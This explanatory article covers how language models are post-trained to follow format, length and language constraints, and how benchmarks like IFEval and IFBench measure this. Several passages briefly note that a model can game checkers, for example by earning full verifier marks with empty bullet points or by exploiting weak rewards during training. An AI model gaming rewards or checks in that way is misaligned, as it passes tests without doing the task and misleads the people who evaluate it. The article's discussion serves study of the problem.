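# How language models are trained to follow instructions on format, length and language, and how their style is tuned

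## What does it mean for a model to follow an instruction, and why must it be trained to?

Instruction following is a language model's ability to do what a user asks, in the form the user asks for. A language model reads and writes text as tokens, units that are often a word or part of a word. Developers of a chat model such as ChatGPT start by training a network on a huge body of text to predict the next token. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model. All later training is called post-training, and it turns the base model into an assistant. Post-training gives the model the habit of answering. It also sets how long, formal and heavily formatted the answers are when the user doesn't specify.

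### What a base model does with an instruction

A base model continues text. Lambert (2025), in the post-training textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a model that may follow the prompt "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?" and then a question about Italy. GPT-3, the base model that OpenAI was selling access to in the early 2020s, did the same kind of thing. According to Fortune (2022), a user who typed "Please explain the moon landing to a six-year old" might well get back more phrases of that kind. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that they asked GPT-3 for a short story, in French, about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. Instead of a story, GPT-3 wrote three more story assignments, in French and on similar themes.

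A pretrained model that doesn't follow an instruction is, in one sense, still doing what it was trained to do. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes pretraining as minimising the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each token of the training text, given the tokens before it. The model can do this well only by matching what tends to come next in documents. What comes after an instruction on a web page may be an answer, another instruction or a copyright notice.

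A careful prompt partly solves the problem. If the user first pastes in a few instructions with their answers, an answer becomes the most likely continuation. Ouyang's team held a small competition to find the best such prefix for GPT-3, and the prefix helped. But 71% of the time, their raters still preferred a post-trained model of the same size to GPT-3 with the prefix.

### Requests, constraints and default style

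One prompt will serve as an example from here to the end: "In French, in three bullet points and at most 60 words, explain why the sky is blue." Its request, the task the user sets, is to explain why the sky is blue. It also carries three constraints, which are conditions on the answer: a language (French), a format (three bullet points) and a length (at most 60 words). This answer meets all of them in about thirty words:

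- La lumière du soleil mêle toutes les couleurs.
- Les molécules de l'air dispersent davantage le bleu que le rouge.
- Ce bleu dispersé nous parvient de toutes les directions du ciel.

A model can fail at the request or at the constraints attached to it. Suppose a user asks for three bullet points in French explaining why the sky is blue. A clear English paragraph on the scattering of light answers the question but ignores the required language and format, while three French bullet points about the tides meet those constraints without answering the question. Ouyang and colleagues had raters record separately whether an answer failed to follow the correct instruction and whether it satisfied a constraint in the instruction. The two can't always be clearly separated, since in "write a haiku about the sky" the form is most of the task. The distinction still matters for training, because a short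 program can count bullet points and words, but a person or another model has to judge whether the explanation is good.

Most prompts set few constraints or none, so the model falls back on a default style, which includes a default length and tone. Lambert contrasts two replies to "How can I improve my sleep quality?" The first, typical of an early model, is a single sentence about regular bedtimes, caffeine and a dark room. The second is a plan with headings, numbered steps for tonight and a bulleted list of daily habits. The user gave no instruction about form, so the difference has to come from what post-training rewarded. Defaults also matter when there is an instruction, because a model that usually writes 300 words has to depart further from its default to write 60 than a model that usually writes less.

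### Supervised fine-tuning

Today's methods began with InstructGPT, which OpenAI announced in January 2022 and which Ouyang's paper describes. The company hired about 40 contractors as labellers and trained GPT-3 in three stages. The prompts came mostly from customers trying out earlier versions of the model, and over 96% of the data was English.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. Labellers wrote model answers, and the training set held about 13,000 prompts. For a prompt x and an example answer y made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training minimises

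loss = −Σⱼ log π(yⱼ | x, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁)

Here π is the policy, the model in training seen as a probability distribution over answers. The loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model gave each token of the example answer, given the prompt and the answer so far. A token with probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and one with probability 0.1 adds 2.30. Pretraining uses the same loss on different text. Developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum so that the model learns to write answers rather than prompts. They also wrap every message in special tokens that show whether it comes from the user or the assistant, and the token that opens the assistant's turn becomes the cue to answer.

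SFT can teach a model to answer a prompt instead of continuing it, and to answer in French when the examples pair French prompts with French answers. It is less suited to teaching constraints because its loss is a sum that gives every token in the answer equal weight. On the sky prompt, the token that ends the answer after the third bullet point determines whether the format is right, but it counts no more than any adjective before it. The loss also includes no bad answers, so the model gets no examples of what to avoid.

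### The reward model

In the second stage, the labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. These pairs, each marked with the answer that ranked higher, are called preference data. OpenAI used comparisons for 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, a language model modified to output a single number r(x, y) as the score of answer y to prompt x.

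The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A beats B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The probability that a rater prefers A to B is the logistic function σ of the difference between their rewards. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73% and a difference of 2 about 88%. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that raters perceive each answer's worth with some random error, so the better answer usually wins. Real raters are about that noisy, with InstructGPT's labellers agreeing with one another on 73% of comparisons. Training minimises −log σ(r(A) − r(B)) over the pairs in which A won, which pushes the winner's reward above the loser's.

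*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that adding the same amount to the scores of all answers to a prompt doesn't change the fit to the data, so only the differences between those scores matter. Each comparison also records only which of two whole answers the labeller preferred, not why. Suppose a labeller compares the 30-word French answer above with a livelier one of 80 words and picks the livelier one. Training then raises the score for whatever distinguishes that answer from the other, including breaking the word limit. If raters generally prefer longer answers, the reward model learns that too.

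### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

In the third stage the policy writes its own answers, here to 31,000 prompts without any human answers, and the reward model scores them. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Training maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. The second is a penalty for drifting from π₀, a frozen copy of the SFT model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π₀) over the policy's own answers, and it is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on answers like those it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy could collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

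The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

The optimal policy takes the SFT model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward. Suppose that, on the sky prompt, the SFT model writes an 80-word answer twenty times as often as a 50-word one, and the reward model scores the shorter answer higher by 1. With β = 1, the short answer's odds against the long one rise by a factor of e, about 2.7, so the optimal policy still writes the long answer about seven times as often. With β = 0.1, the factor is e¹⁰, about 22,000, and the policy writes the short answer about 1,100 times as often. Whether a correct ranking by the reward model changes the behaviour therefore depends on the size of the reward gap, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the SFT model (β), and how rare the better answer was before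 this training.

### What InstructGPT showed

Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. InstructGPT also followed explicit constraints, such as "Write your answer in 2 paragraphs or less", more often than GPT-3. Labellers who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had, which is some evidence that the model had not merely learned the tastes of its own raters. But both groups came from the same two contracting firms, so this is weak evidence of what users in general prefer.

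The paper reports that performance dropped when a prompt had several constraints at once ("list 10 movies made in the 1930's set in France") or asked for a summary in a set number of sentences. The model could answer in French, as it did with the frog story, but it often replied in English to instructions in other languages. The sky prompt combines all three difficulties.

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) puts post-training at under 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, and describes it as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had. That seems right for language, format and length. GPT-3 could already write French and make lists, but it did not reliably do so when a user asked. Lambert accepts this view for light post-training but thinks it is becoming less accurate for the newest models, where reinforcement learning takes a growing share of the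 compute.

### Two later methods: DPO and verifiable rewards

RLHF is cumbersome, since it needs a separate reward model and a policy that keeps generating text during training. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to do without both. They turned the formula for the optimal policy round, so that it expresses the reward through the policy: r(x, y) equals β log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only differences between rewards, so the extra term cancels. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), for a pair in which A won:

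loss = −log σ( β log[π(A | x) / π₀(A | x)] − β log[π(B | x) / π₀(B | x)] )

Each DPO training step makes the preferred response more probable and the rejected one less so, and the step is larger when the model currently ranks the two in the wrong order. DPO also takes much less compute than RLHF. When Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) built *Tülu 3*, a family of models with fully public training data, DPO took about 4 hours on one machine, while RLHF took roughly 28 hours on two, and the average scores were similar.

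The same project named a method that drops preferences altogether. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the RLHF objective, penalty included, and puts a verifier in the place of the reward model. A verifier is a short program v that checks the answer:

maximise E[v(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), with v = 10 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails

(The value 10 was what worked in pilot runs.) Half of the roughly 30,000 training prompts were mathematics problems, and the other half were ordinary instructions with a checkable constraint added. A verifier for the sky prompt would count the bullet points and words and run a language detector. It would give full marks to three bullet points reading "Bleu", "Ciel" and "Soleil", because it cannot check whether they answer the request. Many later systems use GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the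 same prompt.

### Which stage teaches what

In Lambert's rough division, SFT teaches the answer format and the basis of instruction following, preference training (RLHF or DPO) teaches style, and RLVR sharpens skills that a program can check. The stage-by-stage scores of the Tülu 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters support this only in part. In the table, IFEval measures compliance with constraints that a program can check. AlpacaEval 2 gives the percentage of comparisons that a model wins against a reference model, as judged by another language model and corrected for length.

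| Stage completed | IFEval, 8B | AlpacaEval 2, 8B | IFEval, 70B | AlpacaEval 2, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 72.8 | 12.4 | 82.1 | 26.3 |
| DPO | 81.1 | 33.5 | 82.6 | 49.6 |
| RLVR | 82.4 | 34.5 | 83.2 | 49.8 |

Preference training contributed the most to general appeal, as expected. But on the smaller model it also produced most of the gain in compliance, and RLVR added little. This is probably because Lambert and colleagues had included tens of thousands of prompts with explicit constraints in the preference data, and the language model that labelled the pairs graded responses on four qualities, including instruction following. Preference pairs can evidently teach a model to follow constraints when the comparisons depend on whether responses meet them.

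Training recipes have grown longer since then. InstructGPT relied on people for its examples and rankings, while Tülu 3 already drew most of both from other models. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-stage recipe from Amazon that used no new human annotation. It starts with SFT on nine million examples, continues with separate rounds of reinforcement learning for reasoning, coding, instruction following and three kinds of tool use, and ends with RLHF. The team put the rewards that are hardest to cheat early, so that the model would have less time to exploit weak ones. Other developers now train several specialist models and merge their skills into a single model, though Lambert notes that laboratories are far from agreed on this approach.

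The Amazon recipe shows more clearly which training round improved which skill. The instruction-following round raised the score on IFBench, another test of compliance with constraints, from 63.8 to 77.8. The final RLHF round raised the model's win rate in creative writing from 38.6% to 53.0%, and the finished model still scored 76.9 on IFBench. In the instruction-following round, a language model determined the reward by grading against a list of criteria, so large gains in compliance do not depend on a reward that a program can compute.

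## How is compliance with instructions measured?

For constraints that a program can check, researchers run verifiers like those used in RLVR on the model's answers to a fixed set of test prompts. The sky prompt needs the language detector, bullet counter and word counter mentioned earlier. The language detector is a small statistical model that estimates which language the answer is in, and the bullet counter counts the lines that begin with a bullet mark.

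Even these simple checks depend on small decisions about what to count. The French answer given earlier has 30 words if the counter splits the text at spaces, and 31 if it also splits "l'air" at the apostrophe. A bullet counter that recognises only hyphens and asterisks finds no bullets in a list marked with round dots.

Now suppose a model writes three good bullet points in French but uses 75 words. Two of the three checks pass. Constraint-level accuracy, the share of individual constraints that the answers meet, is two thirds for this prompt. Prompt-level accuracy is zero, because it counts a prompt only when the answer meets every constraint. The prompt-level score is closer to what a user cares about, since an answer that is too long for its space is no use however French it is. The constraint-level score is better for finding out which skill a model lacks. (Many papers call it instruction-level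 accuracy.)

### IFEval and the two ways of scoring it

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, which became the most popular benchmark of this kind. The team wanted to avoid the cost of human raters and the biases of LLM judges. IFEval has 25 constraint templates, including a word count, forbidden words, a ban on commas and an answer in JSON, a data format. All three constraints in the sky prompt are among them. To build the 541 test prompts, the team attached one to three constraints to each base task, used a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the phrasing, and then edited the results by hand.

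Strict accuracy applies each check to the answer exactly as the model wrote it, so it fails some answers that a person would accept. In one of Zhou's examples, the user wants an email to end with "P.S. I do like the cake". The model ends with that sentence in bold, and the asterisks that produce the bold type break the match. Loose accuracy therefore also tests copies of the answer with the first line (often "Sure, here it is:"), the last line, and the bold and italic marks removed, separately and in every combination. A constraint counts as met if any of the eight versions, including the original, passes.

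Loose scoring can be too generous, as Zhou and colleagues warned. Suppose a prompt about the sky asks for three bullet points in French and at most 60 words, and the answer has bullet points of 15, 20 and 30 words. At 65 words, it fails the strict length check, but it passes the loose one because removing the last line leaves 35 words. The full text passes the bullet-point check. Loose scoring tests each constraint separately, so the answer gets full marks even at prompt level, although no single version has both three bullet points and at most 60 words. The two methods gave similar results for GPT-4 in November 2023. It scored 76.9% strict and 79.3% loose at prompt level, and 83.6% strict and 85.4% loose at constraint level.

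Models have since come close to a perfect score on IFEval. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, measured OpenAI's GPT-5 at 95.9%. In November 2026 the benchmark tracker LLMReference listed a score of 96.7 for Liquid AI's LFM3-1.7B, which is about a hundredth of the size of GPT-3. Because even a model this small scores so high, IFEval no longer shows much about how models differ.

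### IFBench and the question of overfitting

A model may score well on IFEval because it follows constraints in general, or because it has practised the 25 types that IFEval tests. To distinguish between these explanations, *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduces IFBench, a benchmark built from 58 constraints that IFEval does not contain. They fall into seven categories: count, ratio, words, sentence, format, copy and custom. For example, one ratio constraint requires two statements for every question, and one words constraint requires each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet. The custom category contains one-off tasks, such as listing the countries of Africa in reverse alphabetical order.

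Most of the 300 test prompts combine such constraints with real user messages from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations. The messages come from an unreleased part of WildChat so that no model could have trained on them, and human annotators checked that each constraint suited its prompt. In the single-turn setting, the request and the constraint arrive in one message. In the multi-turn setting, the user first gets an ordinary answer, for example to why the sky is blue, and then asks for a rewrite that meets a constraint, such as using three bullet points.

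Scores on the new constraints were far lower. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), where IFBench's authors work, published these results for models of 2025 alongside the code:

| Model (2025) | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 95.0 | 69.3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 91.3 | 42.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 86.1 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 85.6 | 37.3 |

Pyatkin and colleagues interpret the gap as overfitting: models had learned IFEval's constraints but not the general skill. They have some direct evidence that developers trained models specifically for IFEval. For instance, the technical report on Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B describes making training data by combining instructions with constraints from IFEval's list.

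But the gap doesn't reflect only overfitting, because the team also chose IFBench's constraints to be hard. For example, anyone would find it difficult to write sensible sentences in which each word starts with the next letter of the alphabet. The scores of the smaller Tülu 3 model, whose training stages the previous section compared, offer a rough check. Between SFT and the finished model, its IFEval score rose by 9.6 points and its IFBench score by 8.2, from 20.7 to 28.9. If that training had taught only IFEval's templates, the IFBench score would hardly have risen. So overfitting and the difficulty of the constraints probably both contribute to the gap.

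### Where IFBench stands in late 2026

IFBench was useful for comparing the best models for about a year. On 16 June 2026, the benchmarking organisation Artificial Analysis (2026) removed it from its Intelligence Index, a combined score of general ability, because it no longer separated the leading models well enough. Five weeks earlier, Ai2 (2026) had published an article explaining why IFBench was not saturated. As of late November, Artificial Analysis' public leaderboard, *IFBench Benchmark*, ranked xAI's Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%, ahead of Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each.

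The best model still fails about one prompt in six. Some of these failures may come from faulty or overly rigid checks, in which case even a model that followed every instruction would score below 100%.

The rankings also differ from those for general ability. In the figures Ai2 gave in May, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 57 on the Intelligence Index. On IFBench, Gemini scored 77.1%, while the leading Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis explained that laboratories put most of their post-training effort into coding and tool use, and that gains there rarely carry over to following precise instructions. The scoring may also contribute, because a model loses points on IFBench for putting the request ahead of an odd constraint, but not for neglecting the request while satisfying the constraint.

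Scores from different sources may not be comparable, because they can be computed differently. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* specifies 294 single-turn prompts with five attempts at each, scored loosely at prompt level. Liquid AI's *IFBench* documentation describes the same scoring on all 300 prompts. These two methods should give nearly the same result, but a strict or constraint-level score for the same model could differ by several points.

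### Rubrics for what code cannot check

Code cannot check the explanation itself, or many constraints such as "use a warm tone" or "write for a ten-year-old". Researchers check these with a rubric, a list of criteria that an LLM judge applies to the answer. A rubric for the sky prompt might include "explains that air scatters blue light more than red" and "avoids technical terms".

FollowBench was an early benchmark of this type. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) describes it as covering five kinds of constraint (content, situation, style, format and example), with prompts that get harder level by level. ComplexBench, which has about 1,150 prompts written by people, uses both rules and a language model judge to check responses. This makes sense because a program counts words more reliably than a language model does.

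Meta's *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a more demanding benchmark. Experts wrote 1,645 prompts, each with a rubric of up to 20 criteria. Many of the prompts are the last message of a long conversation. The experts kept only prompts on which a model had failed, so scores are low by design. OpenAI's o3-mini judges each criterion separately, and an answer passes only if it meets them all. In late 2025, GPT-5 scored 77.9% and Gemini 3 Pro 74.7%.

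All-or-nothing scoring gives a model a lower score than the share of individual criteria it meets. On AdvancedIF's single-message prompts, which have 7.4 criteria on average, GPT-5 passed 86.9%. If failures on different criteria were independent, a model could get that score by meeting each criterion about 98% of the time. The judge's errors on individual criteria compound in the same way. A judge that wrongly fails 5% of the criteria an answer has met would reject an answer that meets all seven of its criteria about 30% of the time.

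### How far LLM judges agree with people

LLM judges are accurate on clear cases and poor on disputed ones. For *RubricEval*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) picked 506 cases in which LLM judges had disagreed about whether an answer met a criterion, and had two people label them. They then selected four strong judge models. When all four gave the same verdict, they matched the human label 96.6% of the time. When the four were split, the majority was right in only 69.5% of cases, and the best single judge, OpenAI's o3, in 79.9%.

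The same team built a larger test of 3,486 judgements, split into an easy and a hard part. GPT-4o, a common judge in instruction-following benchmarks, scored 84.4% on the easy part and 56.0% on the hard part, where guessing would give 50%. The hard part contains only criteria on which the four judges kept disagreeing, so GPT-4o's score there understates how well it judges ordinary criteria. The highest score on the hard part, 84.8% for o3, is probably inflated because Pan and colleagues had used o3 as one of the two models that settled the correct labels. Those labels agreed with people on 85% of a sample of 160.

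People also sometimes disagree with one another, which limits what a judge can achieve. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable AI behaviour, six annotators checked whether model responses violated given criteria. They agreed with the LLM judge 86.7% of the time and with each other 88.9% of the time. InstructGPT's labellers, who chose between whole answers, agreed with each other 73% of the time. The tasks are too different for a proper comparison, but it is plausibly easier to agree on one criterion than on overall quality.

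When judge models and people disagree, the judge can be too strict or too lenient. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three judge models were stricter than human experts about whether research plans met rubric criteria, probably because they gave less credit for partial fulfilment. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), the judge was too lenient. When a model responded to the prompt "Explain a belief" by defining the word "belief", the judge rated the answer as closely related to the instruction, but human raters thought the model had failed to follow it. Once the researchers excluded such cases, agreement between the judge and the raters on instruction following came close to their agreement on other measures, such as fluency. They had mostly disagreed about how to interpret the prompt, and a more capable judge would not necessarily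 fix that.

### Do scores survive small rewordings?

Each IFEval prompt tests one wording of an instruction, but users word the same instruction in many ways. In a pilot with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, Dong's team took 48 prompts that set a word count and varied the number from 50 to 800 in steps of ten. They also varied whether the number was a minimum, a maximum or an approximate target. Changing "at most 600 words" to "at most 610" made many answers fail.

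For the main experiment, Dong and colleagues turned each of IFEval's 541 prompts into a set of ten variants. Some variants rephrased the prompt, while others added a harmless constraint or changed the task or a number in the constraint. A model got credit for a set only if it passed all ten. GPT-5 had the best result of the 46 models at 78.4%, down from 95.9% on the original prompts. Qwen3-0.6B, the weakest open model, fell from 58.0% to 22.2%. Rankings also changed. Google's Gemma 3 27B rose from 17th among the open models on IFEval to 7th on the variant sets.

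Much of the size of these drops comes from the scoring rule. A model that passes 95.9% of prompts and fails at random would pass ten in a row only 66% of the time. GPT-5 did better than that, so its failures must cluster on certain prompts. When prompts were only rephrased, GPT-5 passed all four wordings in 90.4% of cases, compared with the 85% that random failures would produce. Extra constraints lowered the pass rate more, to 86.5% of sets of four. Isolating the effect of wording would require comparing these figures with repeated attempts at an identical prompt, because a model that samples its answers may fail on a second try even when the wording stays the same.

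*RAIN-Merging* (2026) compared average accuracy instead and found no loss from rewording. The paper merged a reasoning model with an instruction-tuned one and tested the result on 200 IFEval prompts and three GPT-4o paraphrases of each. The merged model's accuracy on the paraphrases was 1.01 times its accuracy on the originals. This is compatible with Dong's results, because a model can fail some prompts after rewording and pass others it had failed, which leaves the average unchanged. A benchmark average is therefore a fair guide to how often a model complies across many users, but a developer who has found one wording that works can't assume that a slightly different one will.

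## What can a model learn about instructions from examples and preference pairs?

Developers who teach constraints by example need many prompts with constraints, each paired with an answer that meets them. Writing these pairs by hand is slow, so developers usually have a strong language model make them. They commonly add constraints to an ordinary request, have a model generate several answers and keep the ones that pass a check.

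### Making the examples

Lambert and colleagues built Tülu 3's constraint data from 33 handwritten instructions, one or two for each of IFEval's 25 constraint types. They gave GPT-4o one instruction at a time and a persona, such as a machine learning researcher. GPT-4o wrote a new constrained prompt to suit the persona, and then an answer. Using about 250,000 personas kept the prompts varied. The resulting dataset, Persona IF, has 29,980 prompt-answer pairs.

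Other developers have since built on it. *RECAST* (2025) adds further constraints to its prompts, and *ImproveAnyTask* (2026), a system that runs its own post-training experiments, used it in its first round. So a good deal of later training data includes constraint types from a single benchmark.

One reason to stay with 25 types is that somebody has to write a verifier for each new one. AutoIF, a method from Alibaba's Qwen team, has a language model write the verifiers too. In *Self-play with Execution Feedback*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2024) start from a small handwritten set of constraints, which the model rewrites into many more. For each constraint, the model also writes several verifiers and several test cases. A program runs all the verifiers on all the test cases and discards any verifier or test case that is right no more than half the time. The model then translates each surviving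 verifier back into words, and a second model looks for contradictions between the translation and the original constraint. For example, if a verifier for "at most 60 words" actually counts characters, its translation should reveal the error.

The remaining constraints are added to real user messages from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations. The model writes several answers to each message, and an answer is kept if it passes more than half of its verifiers. Some combinations make no sense, such as a news article in two words, so the model also scores how well the parts fit together, and anything below 8 out of 10 is dropped. With GPT-4 as the model, this process reduced 210,000 raw samples to 25,000 SFT examples and 15,000 preference pairs.

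How much the data helped depended mostly on which model made it. These are Qwen2-7B's loose prompt-level scores on IFEval:

| Training of Qwen2-7B | Data made by Qwen2-72B | Data made by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.6 | 43.6 |
| SFT | 44.5 | 52.9 |
| SFT, then DPO on stored pairs | 44.7 | 59.3 |
| SFT, then DPO on the model's own new answers | 46.6 | 59.5 |

Removing every quality check lowered the score of the best model in the middle column by only 2.2 points, while switching to GPT-4 raised it by 12.9. Dong and colleagues link the difference to GPT-4's better coding, but GPT-4 also wrote the answers and produced more of them, so the cause is hard to isolate. Ordinary conversations did not work as well as constrained examples, and the same model's score fell to 33.5 when the team trained it on ShareGPT alone.

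Developers still use this pipeline. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) adapts it to Russian, keeps 43,000 constraints and attaches each to three existing examples. Some of the constraints go into the system message, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before the user writes. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) similarly adds requirements to the system message for coding agents before a teacher model solves the task. Its team tried elaborate generated rubrics but settled on simple templates, and reports that the data improved both compliance and the share of coding tasks solved.

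### Starting from the answer

Keeping only the answers that pass removes most of the hard prompts, so the dataset contains few examples of the combinations of constraints that models most need training on. Pyatkin and colleagues had five models answer prompts with up to five constraints each. The models met every constraint on between 6% and 26% of prompts. Of those successes, 54% were on prompts with a single constraint and only 2% on prompts with five.

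Back-translation avoids the problem by starting with an existing answer and adding constraints to the prompt that the answer already meets. Suppose a dataset holds the 30-word French answer about the blue sky, written for a user who set no constraints. A script counts the words and adds "between 20 and 40 words" to the prompt, and a language model adds "use three bullet points" based on the answer's layout. No model had to follow these constraints to produce the answer.

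*Constraint Back-translation Improves Complex Instruction Following of Large Language Models* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2024) applied this to 4,500 answers of more than 300 words from existing datasets. Llama 3 70B wrote the constraints and then checked them against the answer. Scripts handled six types of constraint, including length, on which language models are unreliable. The team then built 13,500 examples, each combining six to eight constraints. Training on these and on ShareGPT conversations raised Mistral 7B's average IFEval score from 25.2 to 54.5, and DPO on general preference data raised it further to 59.3.

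The answers may also be better than ones written to meet constraints. Qi's team had Llama 3 70B answer 100 prompts with and without their constraints, and GPT-4o gave the unconstrained answers full marks more often for qualities such as coherence. Their Mistral model also won 60.6% of length-corrected comparisons with Conifer, a model trained on answers that GPT-4 wrote to fit given constraints. But Conifer was clearly better at following style constraints, such as writing like Shakespeare. Back-translation can only yield constraints for styles already in its source answers, and these answers were all rather alike.

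### Turning checks into preference pairs

When a check passes one answer and fails another, the two answers form a preference pair for DPO. In Pyatkin's version, the preferred answer meets every constraint and the rejected one misses at least one, which gave usable pairs for 31,751 prompts. In AutoIF, the rejected answer must fail every verifier.

Tülu 3's Persona IF pairs are built without a verifier. GPT-4o rewrites a prompt to loosen one constraint, for example from 60 words to 150, and answers the new version. That answer is on topic and well written but too long for the original prompt, so it becomes the rejected answer. The two answers then differ mainly in whether they meet the constraint, which is what DPO should learn. Almost 20,000 such pairs raised IFEval scores substantially in *Tulu 3*'s trials. A second set of about 26,000 pairs, in which verifiers had confirmed the preferred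 answer, added only 1 point, probably because nobody checked the rejected answers. A model can't learn about length from a pair in which both answers keep to 60 words.

Constraints such as "in an encouraging tone" have no verifier, but changing the prompt still works as a way to produce rejected answers. *STAIF* (Hong, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) generates three rejected answers for each prompt, using three altered versions of it: one with half of these constraints removed, one with all of them removed and one with their meaning reversed. Training the 8B Tülu 3 SFT model with three rejected answers per prompt gave a strict IFBench score of 35.0, compared with 31.6 for one.

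### What Tülu 3 learned at each stage

DPO raised the smaller Tülu 3 model's score from 72.8 to 81.1 on IFEval and from 20.7 to 25.5 on IFBench. This removed 31% of the remaining failures on IFEval but only 6% of those on IFBench. The difference suggests that training on the preference pairs mostly improved performance on the kinds of constraint they contained, although IFBench's constraints are also harder.

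*Tulu 3* tests this more directly by retraining the SFT model without its persona data and measuring it on IFEval and IFEval-OOD. IFEval-OOD has 52 constraints that are not in IFEval, some of which later reappear in IFBench.

| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFEval-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| SFT without persona data | 53.6 | 18.0 |
| SFT | 72.8 | 17.6 |
| SFT, then DPO | 81.1 | 23.9 |

The persona data raised the score by 19 points on the constraints it covered but did not raise it on new ones. It also included mathematics and coding examples, but these are unlikely to explain a gain on IFEval. DPO improved this model's score on new constraints, but not the 70B model's, which was 26.8 before and 26.4 after. Small differences on IFEval-OOD mean little, since leaving out ordinary user conversations raised the 8B score by 3.2 points.

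Broader data seems to carry over better. Hong's team trained the same Tülu 3 SFT model on about 31,000 prompts in Chinese and English, with 7.8 constraints each on average. Its strict IFBench score rose from 22.1 to 28.6 with further SFT and to 32.9 with DPO. On IFEval the two methods were nearly equal, at 77.4 and 78.2. Hong and colleagues ran each experiment once, but a gain of more than 10 points is unlikely to be chance. Examples and pairs can therefore improve compliance with unfamiliar constraints, and Tülu 3's narrow list was probably part of what held it back. (GRPO did better than DPO in Pyatkin's comparison on the same prompts.)

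### Does this training teach a skill or bring one out?

One view, which OpenAI took of InstructGPT, is that post-training mainly unlocks what the base model can already do. This is often called the superficial alignment hypothesis. Its best-known support is LIMA (2023), a dataset whose 1,030 carefully chosen examples were enough to produce a good assistant.

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on LIMA's answers alone, with an empty prompt, so no example showed which answer belonged to which instruction. An LLM judge compared this model with one trained on the full instruction-answer pairs, correcting for answer length. The model trained on answers alone won 43.3% of the comparisons, where 50% would mean equal quality, and the base model, with no further training, won 2.4%. OLMo-7B, whose developers had not deliberately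 put instruction data into pretraining, gave almost the same result.

Even training on the wrong kind of answers helped. Llama-2-7B won 22.9% of comparisons after training only on poems, and 23.7% after training only on school mathematics problems. Both models wrote ordinary answers to ordinary questions, though the mathematics model tended to end its answers with four hash marks and a number, as its training examples did. The exception was a model trained on chess games, which answered nearly everything with more chess and won 2.1%.

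Kung and Peng had earlier raised similar doubts in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (2023). They removed either the task description or the worked example from the training prompts, and, according to Hewitt, performance fell less than expected.

A result in Qi's work suggests the same. The recipe also trains the model on the reverse task, naming the constraints when given the prompt and the answer. The Mistral model averaged 54.5 on IFEval when trained on both tasks and 53.9 when trained on only the reverse task, which gave it no practice in writing the constrained answers. The model had learned to answer from the ShareGPT conversations, and it is unclear how much of the score came from those alone.

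But Hewitt's comparisons measure whether an answer is good, not whether it meets a constraint such as a word limit, and a good explanation of why the sky is blue may still run to 200 words. The evidence for the first view is weaker on constraints. In Tülu 3's SFT, practice on 25 types of constraint did not help with others. If SFT merely brought out a general ability to comply, it should have helped, much as practice on poems helped with recipes. The base model may have been unable to meet the unfamiliar constraints, so that SFT had nothing to bring out, but in that case compliance with them has to be taught.

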